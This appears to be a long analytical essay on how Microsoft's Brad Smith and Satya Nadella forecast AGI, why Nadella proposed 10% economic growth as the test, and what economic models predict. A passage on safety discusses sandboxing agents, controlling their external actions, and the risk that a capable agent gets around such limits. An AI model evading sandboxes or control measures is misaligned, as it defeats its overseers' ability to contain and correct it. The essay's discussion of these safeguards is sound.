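This part of the forecast is very hard to get wrong, because it fits AGI arriving in 2027, 2040 or 2075. Only an arrival within a year or two would clearly have refuted it, and Smith had already ruled out most of that period with his 12-month forecast. He mainly added that he expected AGI to come eventually.

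Smith's phrase doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preparing for an early arrival of AGI, because a minister could use it to justify either a crash programme or a slow inquiry. A wide range can be honest, since nobody knew in 2023 when AGI would arrive, and many experts would have given ranges nearly as wide. But a careful forecaster can be uncertain and still give a government something to plan with, for instance by putting the chance of AGI at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045.

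Smith gave a more precise timeline for danger than for AGI. In his interview with The Canadian Press the same month, he said he saw no existential risk from AI over the next decade. He may have thought AGI was more than ten years away, in which case "years" was misleadingly short. Or he may have thought AGI could come sooner without threatening anyone's existence, in which case he should have explained why computers more powerful than people would be safe. He doesn't seem to have said which he meant.

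Smith's forecast is consistent with the remarkable progress AI had made by late 2026, because his range of "years" to "many decades" includes three years. That progress makes the short end of the range more important than it sounded in London, where "many decades" reassured people.

### Why work on safety before AGI is close

Although Smith thought superintelligence was a long way off, in the same conversation he repeated his call for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. He had made the same argument three months earlier without any timeline. As Taylor reported, Smith told CNBC that any government, military or other organisation that automates critical infrastructure with AI needs people who can slow it down or turn it off.

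This is sensible for two reasons. Laws and technical standards take years to write, so a country that waits until AGI is near will probably have them too late. And even a mediocre AI system could cause a blackout if a power company gave it enough control, so a brake for the grid would have been worth having in 2023 even if AGI were impossible.

A belief about timing affects which safety work makes sense. Someone who expects AGI in 40 years can fund basic research and let regulators learn from small accidents, while someone who expects it in three would want emergency powers, tests of unreleased models and perhaps a halt to the largest training runs. In March 2023, more than a thousand technologists and researchers had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Smith's forecast weakened the case for a pause but not the case for ordinary regulation. That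 position suited a company that was building data centres, though it would also have been the right one if his timeline was correct.

### "Sparks of AGI"

Other people at Microsoft had sounded far more excited. In March 2023, fourteen of its researchers, led by Sébastien Bubeck, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper about an early version of GPT-4. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reported that they called the model "a significant step towards AGI". They defined AGI as systems whose broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, are "at or above human-level".

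The team gave GPT-4 unusual tasks and judged the answers themselves instead of relying on standard benchmarks. A New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished describes several of these tasks. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also had it write a program that drew a unicorn, then deleted the code for the horn and asked it to repair the drawing, which it did.

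The researchers made such odd requests because the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. A model might have memorised a drawing of a unicorn, but that wouldn't be enough to find which piece of a damaged program was missing and where the horn should go. The weakness is that the researchers both chose the tasks and marked the answers. Impressive answers are also little evidence of how often the model fails, and Ece Kamar, one of the team, told the newspaper that the behaviour was "not always consistent".

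Bubeck and his colleagues acknowledged much of this. They described their approach as subjective and informal, and granted that it might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. They called GPT-4 "only a first step" towards more generally intelligent systems, according to Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 shows human-level performance* (2023). GPT-4 fell well short of their own definition in at least one respect, because it began each conversation with no memory of the last and so could hardly learn from experience.

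Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests, because the team had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of turning research papers into public-relations pitches. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, admitted to The New York Times that they had picked the word "sparks" partly to capture other researchers' imagination.

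The paper and Smith's forecast are compatible, because a significant step towards AGI can still leave a long way to go, and Bubeck's team gave no date. Still, "so-called AGI" was an odd phrase for Microsoft's president to use, since the company's scientists had put the term in the paper's title eight months earlier. Microsoft had also reorganised parts of its laboratories to pursue the idea, with a group under Bubeck.

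### Who at Microsoft signed the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, five days after Smith launched his safety-brake plan, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about AI. They said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed it in full.

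Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer and one of the "Sparks" researchers. Other signatories include the Microsoft researchers Adam Tauman Kalai, Roland Fernandez and Jennifer Waldern, and Marcelo Camara, a security adviser for Latin America. Bill Gates also signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running Inflection AI. Neither Nadella nor Smith is among the hundreds of names displayed.

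The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, but Microsoft's two leaders did not. Their absence is weak evidence of what they believed, because Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's publicly traded parent company, isn't on the list either.

The signatures are harder to reconcile with what Smith said in November. The statement gives no timeline, so Scott and Horvitz could have signed it while expecting AGI to be decades away. But Smith spoke as though Microsoft had a settled view when he ruled out an existential threat over the next decade. Two of the company's top scientists had just ranked that risk with nuclear war, and few people would wait ten years to worry about nuclear war.

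### What happened to the forecast in 2024 and 2025

Smith doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn his AGI timeline in 2024 or 2025, when he mostly talked about other subjects. In January 2025 he called AI "the electricity of our age" and said Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion on it that financial year, according to Fortune (2025). The titles of his posts on Microsoft's policy blog over the next few months mentioned trade, quantum computing and America's race with its rivals, but not AGI.

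Smith made a new forecast in July 2025, about how quickly AI would spread through society. In an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), he said that electricity and the telephone took half a century or more to reach 80% of Americans because workers had to string wires to every home. Radio needed no wires and the internet used existing ones, so each took 15 to 20 years. AI can also use existing networks, and Smith put it among the technologies that take "20 years or less". He doubted that it could take less than ten, because people have to change their habits.

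This is a better forecast than "years, if not many decades", because he gave his reasons and the range is narrower. But it is a forecast of everyday use, and most people might not use AGI every day until 2040 even if a company built it in 2028. Slow adoption also wouldn't delay every danger. One person with a model that can design a virus could start an epidemic, and an AI system inside a laboratory could help build its successor even if the public never used it.

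In November 2025 Smith talked about the risk of a financial bubble in AI, which he thought the industry would avoid as long as everyone stayed "thoughtful and disciplined", as Edwards reported. He came closest to discussing superintelligence again in June 2026, when an interviewer asked what he would have told that year's graduates. He said he believed the human spirit was "far greater" than any AI people were likely to build, according to GeekWire's *Graduates jeering AI are ‘telling us what we need to hear’* (2026). He was encouraging worried students, and his answer left open whether he still thought AGI might be decades away.

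## 2025: Nadella calls AGI claims benchmark hacking and proposes growth as the test

Smith said little about AGI in 2025, but interviewers kept asking Nadella about it. He gave his best-known answer in the 19 February episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* (2025). According to its description, the episode would explain why he "doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth".

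In the full transcript that Patel published, Nadella objects to how people define AGI and offers 10% growth as what a real AI revolution ought to produce, without saying when it will come. He comes closest to a forecast in a joke. When Patel teases him that Microsoft might one day be worth as much as the world economy, he replies that the world would be growing at 10%, "so we'll be fine".

### From Microsoft's revenue to the world's growth

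Nadella proposed the growth test in answer to a question about Microsoft's AI revenue. Patel pointed out that Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, which would reach $130 billion in about four years at its current growth rate, and asked what the company would do with so much intelligence. Nadella said he wanted to look at the economy before getting to Microsoft's revenue.

Nadella's argument, with its steps filled in, starts from AI companies' claim that intelligence is about to become cheap and abundant, a change they compare to the Industrial Revolution. Nearly every business uses intelligence, so if it becomes abundant, businesses should produce more and the economy should grow faster. But the developed world was growing at about 2% a year, so either intelligence was not yet abundant or people were not yet doing much with it. A company's announcement that it had reached AGI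 would change neither, while a surge in growth would be evidence that something had changed. He therefore dismissed "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Nadella also said the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies that sell it. The gains couldn't "just be supply-side", he said, so building new data centres wouldn't be enough unless customers got more done with them.

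Nadella wrongly guessed that the developed world's 2% growth would be zero after inflation, though he added that he was no economist. The usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so rich countries were still growing slowly.

### 10%, 7% or 5%

Nadella gave three very different growth targets in quick succession, first 10%, then 7%, then 5% after inflation for the developed world. A few sentences later he settled on "the world growing at 10%".

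| Growth per year | Output doubles in about | What Nadella applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | The developed world in 2025 |
| 5% | 14 years | The developed world, after inflation |
| 7% | 10 years | Unclear |
| 10% | 7 years | The world |

At 5%, rich countries would be growing two and a half times as fast as they were in 2025. At 10%, the world economy would be growing about three times as fast as usual. Patel put its size at roughly $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add about $10 trillion in the first year. The 7% may have been a more modest target for the world. Nadella did not say whether it included inflation, so it may instead have been the 5% for rich countries plus 2% inflation.

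The targets for the world and for rich countries are hard to reconcile. Rich countries produce around 60% of the world's output, so if they grew at 5%, everyone else would have to grow at 17% or 18% for the world to reach 10%. Nadella probably didn't mean that, as he was talking off the cuff. His point was that growth should be several times faster than it was.

Still, using the test requires knowing which growth figure counts and for how long. American output grew by about 6% in 2021 as the country recovered from the pandemic. That would pass the 5% test for a rich country, but AI had almost nothing to do with it. Nadella did not say how many years of fast growth he would want, or how he would separate AI's contribution from other causes.

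### What he meant by "benchmark hacking"

Developers hack a benchmark when they tune an AI system to score well on it without giving the system the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Nadella could have been complaining that test scores mislead, that companies should not judge their own success, or that AGI is the wrong goal.

Nadella's words best fit the complaint about companies judging themselves, because he was talking about "self-claiming" and his "us" included Microsoft. The complaint was fair, since a company that announces AGI gets publicity and investors, and nobody else has agreed to its definition. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also gave it a reason to dislike such announcements.

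The evidence that he was attacking test scores is weaker. The word "benchmark" suggests it, but he did not mention any test or score in the interview, and he is willing to cite benchmarks when they favour Microsoft. On the company's earnings call that October, he said outside benchmarks ranked a new feature of its Copilot assistant "best in class", according to the transcript from Microsoft (2025).

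Nadella thought AGI was a poor measure of progress, which is a much milder claim than saying that nobody should build it. He complained about "AGI hype" and told Patel that the race was to create something the world uses, not just to build a model. But he also wanted data centres that could train the next big model, and in November he said Microsoft would build its own superintelligence team. Some of the press thought he was rejecting AGI as a goal. Futurism's *Popping Balloons* went too far when it wrote that he wanted the industry to look for real-world value "instead of mindlessly running after fantastical ideas like AGI". The headline of The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* was closer to the transcript because it kept the word "self-claiming".

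### Why not spend $800 billion?

Patel then asked why Microsoft was spending only $80 billion, rather than "like $800 billion", if Nadella thought the world economy might grow by 10% a year and computing power was the bottleneck.

Nadella agreed with the reasoning but explained why he wouldn't act on it. He said that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that a company can "go off the rails completely" if it believes its own hype about supply. He therefore watched Microsoft's revenue from inference, which means running finished models for customers. He was willing to build ahead of demand, but before making a bigger investment he wanted evidence that the previous one had produced sales.

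Patel saw a contradiction, because Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell, and the investors who built the railways did not wait for ticket revenue. Nadella replied that "there was a lot of money lost". He expected AI companies and governments to overbuild as well, and looked forward to renting their spare capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

The disagreement depends on how likely a jump in growth is and how much of the extra output Microsoft would collect. To take invented numbers, suppose world growth jumps from 3% to 10% at once, and Microsoft collects 5% of the extra output for five years, roughly the working life of its chips. It would take in about $6.2 trillion before running costs. The extra $720 billion would then be worth spending if the chance of such a jump were above about 12%. If Microsoft collects only 1%, the chance would have to be nearly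 60%. Nadella had just said that technology companies would not be the big winners, so his caution was consistent with his argument. His caution also suggests that he did not expect 10% growth within a few years.

By autumn Nadella looked somewhat too cautious. Microsoft's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in one quarter, a rate of about $140 billion a year, but the company still couldn't keep up with demand. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts on Microsoft's October call that she had expected to catch up and had not. The next day, in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked Nadella whether Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have grown faster with more computing power, and Nadella said "Absolutely".

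Nadella still had a reason not to take Patel's advice. He also told BG2 that his biggest problem was a shortage of electricity and finished buildings, and that he could end up with chips in storage that he had nowhere to plug in. Because of those shortages, spending ten times as much would not have increased Microsoft's computing power tenfold.

### Offices, courts and wages

Nadella expected several things to slow the adoption of AI even after it could do the work, the most ordinary being office routine. Before email and spreadsheets, he said, a multinational company prepared its sales forecast by fax, and somebody typed the numbers into a memo that arrived just in time for the next quarter. The spreadsheet became useful only once people changed the whole process. He compared the change offices now had to make to Lean, the method factories use to find and remove waste step by step, and said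 it would take time.

Nadella thought the law might be the biggest limit. Only people and the organisations they set up can own property, hold rights and be liable for damage, so even a very powerful AI system would act on authority delegated by a person. He said that "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that,'" and that nobody could deploy such a system unless a human indemnified it by promising to cover the losses.

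This describes a bank or hospital buying AI from a supplier well. It is wrong as a general claim, because anyone can download and run an open model the same afternoon, even if its licence disclaims all liability. A developer that uses a powerful model internally doesn't need a customer's trust or a supplier's indemnity either. The threat of a lawsuit also works only if the damage is small enough for someone to pay for. So his argument helps to explain why growth might lag behind AI's abilities, but the courts would offer little protection against a catastrophe.

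Patel raised a similar problem, which is that countries have different laws and an AI takeoff would need only one permissive country. Nadella accepted that there would be cybercriminals and rogue states, but said that the world knows how to deal with them and does not tolerate them. That is too optimistic, since decades of sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

Patel argued that 10% growth would probably require something like AGI. The extra output would soon reach tens of trillions of dollars, he said, and the world's wages total about $60 trillion, so AI would have to do, or help with, an enormous share of human work. Nadella replied that democracies cannot function if capital earns a return and labour does not. He thought society would come to value different kinds of work, and gave the example of the person who helps him with physical therapy. If that didn't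 happen, he said, people would not let companies deploy AI, which would be another limit on its spread.

He called this view simple and perhaps naive, and he was right to doubt it. His benchmark seems to require AI to do much of the work people are now paid for, but he would accept this only if people still earned a good living. Both are possible if the new work pays well, as he hoped, but this again assumes that machines won't learn the new work too.

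### What he said about safety

After bringing up Sydney, Patel asked how Microsoft would prevent a similar failure in swarms of agents that might coordinate with each other. Nadella said Microsoft sets aside computing power for alignment research and that some of the problems are real science.

Most of his answer, though, was about controlling the environment an AI system runs in. Microsoft monitors its ordinary software for attacks and faults after release, and Nadella wanted the same for AI. He also wanted to deploy agents only where people could limit what the agents do and at what scale, with Microsoft accepting its share of the liability.

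Patel asked what minimum assurance Nadella would want before letting an agent run a large company. Nadella suggested being strict before AI gets a physical body. He also wanted guarantees that an agent could not leave its sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps a program away from everything else. Patel pointed out that agents had already left, since they could search the web. Nadella then proposed controlling what they do outside. For example, an agent might write code to work out an answer, and the system could delete the code afterwards instead of letting the agent release it.

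These are sensible precautions, and a company can start on them before anyone solves alignment. They have the same weakness as Smith's safety brakes, since a capable enough agent may find a way around its limits. The exchange also shows how quickly companies can drop a limit that makes a product less useful, as they had given agents web access because agents are worth more with it.

Patel asked Nadella open questions about what could go wrong with superhuman AI. Nadella brought up runaway AI, cybercriminals and rogue states, and said that alignment had to work and be "verifiable in some way". He did not mention human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or the use of AI to kill large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered virus. He could have raised these dangers, but Patel didn't ask about them directly, so the omission is weak evidence of what Nadella believed. He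 mostly answered as the head of a business, discussing who would be liable, what customers would trust and what the public would permit.

### Powerful machines and human thinking

Near the end, Patel said he still wasn't sure whether Nadella thought AGI was "a thing". Nadella answered that new kinds of mental work appear as machines take over the old ones. Patel objected that although horses can still cross ground that cars can't, nobody employs millions of horses any more, and asked whether the same could happen to people.

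Nadella replied that this was a comparison on "one very narrow dimension". He said people have put such a high value on the narrow set of skills they call cognitive labour for only about 200 years. If AI invents new materials, he said, people can still do everything else they do. He asked why powerful thinking machines couldn't exist alongside humans who keep their "cognitive agency", meaning their ability to think and decide for themselves.

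This is a reasonable hope about what makes life worthwhile, but it doesn't answer the point about horses, which was about employment. Someone can still think as well as ever and find that nobody will pay them to do it.

Patel also asked whether Microsoft might ever put an AI on its board. Nadella answered a different question, describing a "facilitator agent" that would remember earlier meetings and keep the human directors on topic. He mentioned the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people can take in and weigh only so much, and said a "cognitive amplifier" could help with that. An amplifier strengthens a person's thinking and leaves the person in charge. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he said no to an AI board member, but he did not say whether an AI could one day have a director's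 judgement.

### October 2025: "broad" intelligence before general

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October, and Nadella appeared the same day on a live technology talk show at a software developers' conference (TBPN (2025)). When the hosts brought up someone declaring AGI, he told them to forget general intelligence for now, because the first step was "broad intelligence". He was talking about what the industry calls jagged intelligence, where a model can be very good at one task and very bad at another that looks no harder.

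Nadella wanted systems that people could trust "at two nines, three nines, four nines", according to TBPN's edited transcript. Engineers use these terms for 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% reliability. These small differences matter a great deal in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, about 99%. He said nobody could claim to have general intelligence until systems were that dependable.

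This is a better test of AGI than growth in one respect, because an outsider could run it on a particular system and get an answer within weeks. Nadella also does not seem to have distrusted benchmarks as such, since he said the way to show this reliability was with "a great benchmark".

He returned to growth in the same interview, calling it "the only rate limiter". He said technology made up 4% or 5% of the economy and might reach 10% or 15%, because the rest of the economy would have grown faster. That can't be right as he put it, since technology's share rises only if technology grows faster than everything else. The predicted rise is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in February about who would win, because technology companies would be among the biggest winners if they doubled or tripled their share of a much larger economy.

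On 29 October, Keith Weiss, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, asked whether AGI or anything else might weaken Microsoft's position. Nadella expected intelligence to stay jagged "for a long time", even if models improved exponentially. According to Microsoft, he then said he did not think AGI, "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", would arrive any time soon. His forecast applied only to that definition. He was talking to investors, for whom this was good news, because some of Microsoft's rights would last "until AGI or through 2030".

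Gerstner dropped the qualification within a day. On 30 October, he wrongly told Nadella and Altman that Nadella had said "nobody's even close to getting to AGI". He asked whether the two companies would have to call in their expert panel in the next two or three years. Nadella did not correct him or give a date. He told BG2 that the process was good, that AI would keep getting more capable, and that the real goal was to get it into people's hands.

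### November 2025: early innings

Nadella returned to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode dated 12 November, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, joined them. Nadella started from the idea that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but said it was "still early innings". He thought superintelligence would need another five to eight breakthroughs.

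Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella to imagine a model that learns on the job in every office at once and pools what it learns, which Patel compared to an intelligence explosion. If only one model did that, Nadella said, it would be "game set match". But he doubted that one model would win in every industry and country, noting that no single database had. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites this as evidence that he doesn't believe in AGI. A reader who replied to the post disagreed, pointing out that people have general intelligence and employers still don't want copies of one person for every job. The reader was right, because Nadella was predicting how many companies would share the market, and several of them could have AGI.

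In the same conversation, he also described something close to AGI. In one possible future, he said, a company gives an AI agent a computer and the agent works "fully autonomously". Microsoft would then sell software and security for each agent as well as each human user. That goes well beyond the AI he had described in February, which mostly sorted his email and asked him for instructions. His most consistent position in 2025 was that very capable AI was coming but not close, and that Microsoft would earn money from it whenever it arrived.

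Patel asked what a company should do if it thinks that what Altman expects in three years will come around 2040. Nadella didn't accept or reject the date. He said Microsoft should treat its researchers' computing power as a research expense, increase it steadily, and base the rest on customer demand.

He was just as careful about OpenAI's finances. Patel asked whether he believed the AI laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in annual revenue by 2027 or 2028. Nadella answered that an independent laboratory has to "put some numbers out there" to raise money and pay for its computing. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had performed well so far and that he felt great about what they had done. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was $13 billion, though Altman said it was well above that. From $13 billion, revenue would have to nearly triple each year to reach $100 billion in 2027, or double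 each year to reach it in 2028.

Two weeks earlier, with Altman beside him, he had told BG2 that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can beat its past plans and still publish a forecast designed to attract investors. But he never said he believed the $100 billion figure. He had good reason to be polite about it, because OpenAI would need a lot of revenue to pay for the cloud services it had just promised to buy from Microsoft.

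Nadella also gave a rough timetable for his growth test. He told Patel that the Industrial Revolution produced growth only after about 70 years of diffusion, because people had to change how they worked before new machines made much difference. He thought AI might take 20 years, "if we're lucky," or 25, rather than 70 or even 150. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in 2022, the surge in growth would come between 2042 and 2047, however capable AI had become by then.

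## Whether economic growth is a good test of AGI

Nadella called 10% growth the real benchmark, a rate the world economy has never reached in any year. In the first year, a $100 trillion economy would add about $7 trillion more at that rate than at an ordinary 3%. After a decade, it would produce $259 trillion a year, compared with $134 trillion at 3%.

Growth during the Industrial Revolution was much slower than this. Most modern estimates put British growth between 1780 and 1830 at 1% to 2% a year, and a rising population accounted for a good part of it. Rich countries were already growing about that fast in 2025. Britain's growth was remarkable because it never really stopped.

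China has come closest to Nadella's figure, with output growing by about 10% a year on average from 1980 to 2010. But China was catching up with richer countries, as hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to factories and offices, where they used machines and methods already invented elsewhere. The richest countries can't grow by copying others in this way. The world economy's fastest long period of growth was probably 1950 to 1973, at about 5% a year, when Europe and Japan were rebuilding and then catching up with America.

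The American record gives the strongest reason to doubt that a great invention will show up in the growth rate. Average income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), which cites an essay by Charles Jones of Stanford University. Electric light, the car, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. The computer would also have failed a test based on growth, even though, as Jones points out, an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s.

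### What the test gets right

Growth has advantages as a test. Government statisticians calculate it, publish their methods and correct their mistakes, and no AI company can train a model to score well on it. It also reflects failures that a benchmark can miss. Suppose an AI agent drafts contracts in seconds, but a lawyer has to spend an hour checking each one. The agent might look superhuman on a benchmark, but the law firm would produce hardly more than before.

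Growth also reflects how much people use AI, which is what most of them will notice. Economic output is a better guide than a mathematics exam score to whether AI has made the country richer.

Economic growth is harder to game than a benchmark, but spending on AI can raise it without the AI doing any useful work. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre, the construction and any equipment made in the country count as output in the year they are produced, even if the building then stands empty. An investment bubble would therefore look like success for a while. Productivity, meaning output per hour worked, is a somewhat better measure, and productivity in the industries that buy AI would be better still because it would exclude data centre construction.

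### Why growth can lag behind ability

Research by economists supports Nadella's point that offices need time to change how they work. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who noted that growth could even slow at first while firms reorganise, as happened with electricity and computers. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs.

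Suppose a hospital with 1,000 staff takes 50 of them off normal duties for two years to redesign its work around AI. Its measured productivity dips because it treats fewer patients with the same number of paid hours. The 50 staff are developing better procedures and training their colleagues, but statisticians count little of this work as investment. When the new system works, the hospital treats more patients than ever and its productivity jumps. A sceptic who looked at the figures in the second year would conclude that AI had made the hospital worse.

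Even after everyone has reorganised, tasks that AI cannot do may limit total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in 2019. Suppose a crew needs ten months to deliver a house, two for drawings and permits and eight for construction. If AI makes the drawings and permits instant, the crew delivers a house every eight months, which is 25% more houses per year. Making the AI a thousand times better at drawings and permits adds nothing more, because construction still takes eight months.

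The same reasoning works for a whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, total output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The house example corresponds to σ = 0.5.

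| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from infinitely good software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinitely good cognitive labour (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which makes the gain from automating all cognitive labour about 19%. A machine that could do everything people do at a computer, perfectly and for almost nothing, would be AGI by most definitions. Yet if its benefits arrived evenly over ten years, they would lift growth from 2% to a bit under 4%. If they arrived fast enough to raise growth to 10%, the economy would meet Nadella's test for a little over two years and then fall below it.

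The calculation probably understates the gain, because it assumes that the office workers whose jobs the machine took do no other work. If all of them moved into the remaining work and were as productive there, output of that work might rise by up to half, and the total gain could approach 78%. Over ten years that would mean growth of about 8% a year, not far short of Nadella's mark. The 78% is a ceiling, since most people would be less productive at first in a new job, as an accountant retraining as an electrician would be. Still, the gap between 19% and 78% shows how much the gain depends on what work the displaced workers find.

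Economic growth also leaves out some of AI's benefits. Suppose someone would have paid a lawyer $500 for a will but gets an equally good one free from a chatbot. She is better off, yet measured output falls by $500 unless the lawyer finds other work. Better health is a larger omission, because extra years of healthy retirement would hardly show up in the growth figures. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than any effect AI has on growth.

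### From 0.71% in ten years to 18% a year

Leading economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares a projection by Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, with scenarios by Anton Korinek. Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year.

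Acemoglu got his figure of about 0.7% by multiplying three assumptions: AI could affect about 20% of work, firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. The 23% is the weakest, because it came from a study of computer vision and is poor evidence about AI agents that can work on a problem for a day. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti.

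At the other end, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers AI that can replace human labour broadly. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are no extra people to work with them. If AI systems can do the people's work too, a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers as well as more machines. These produce more profits to reinvest, and some of the AI workers do research that improves the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly raise economic growth about tenfold. They examined nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They found that none decisively ruled out such growth, but the objections together left them without much confidence that it would happen.

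GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, puts this loop into equations. Investors buy computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The model can produce growth far above 10%. Its results depend heavily on how much computing power it would take to automate all human work, which nobody knows.

Jones and Tonetti used historical data to estimate the speed of this process. They estimated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital). They expect growth to accelerate for at least the next 50 years, but how quickly depends on how fast machines improve. If machines across the economy keep improving at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast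 as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040.

These results are preliminary, and one of the main inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. Halving the resulting automation rate changes several of their historical estimates a good deal.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to these weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. Economists treat them as a serious constraint, but many AI researchers don't. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. The two sides mostly agree that growth would explode if machines could do everything, but disagree about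 how long the last few tasks will take to automate, which a coding benchmark score can't settle.

The newest estimates come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's research institute published in September. They describe three possible paths to 2030 and don't say how likely each one is:

- In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate.
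- In the substantial scenario it is 8.3% higher. The authors also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical respondent's expectations came out close to this.
- In the extreme scenario it is 32% higher, and output is growing by 15% a year by 2030. AI then does almost half of today's cognitive work.

Only the extreme scenario passes Nadella's test. It leaves out advanced robots and gets very little growth from faster research, which in the model still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. The difference between this scenario and the much slower historical one comes from how quickly AI improves, how widely firms use it and how easily they can work around whatever it can't do. It doesn't depend on which economist to believe, because Jones is an author of both.

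### 2026 as a trial

By late 2026 AI could do far more than when Nadella proposed his test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. AI had also begun to settle famous problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

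The economic figures from the same months look fairly normal. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so growth in those three months was about 1.1%. The average annual rate since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth was forecast to slow to 2.9% in the next quarter, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026).

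One good quarter is also weak evidence when growth is this uneven. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.2% at the end of 2025. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth in 2026 of 2.3% in the United States, 2.1% in advanced economies and 3.1% for the world. World growth had been 3.5% in 2025, so the forecast was for it to move further from 10%.

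Productivity growth was no more dramatic. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%. Over the full year the increase was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is close to the American average since the 1940s.

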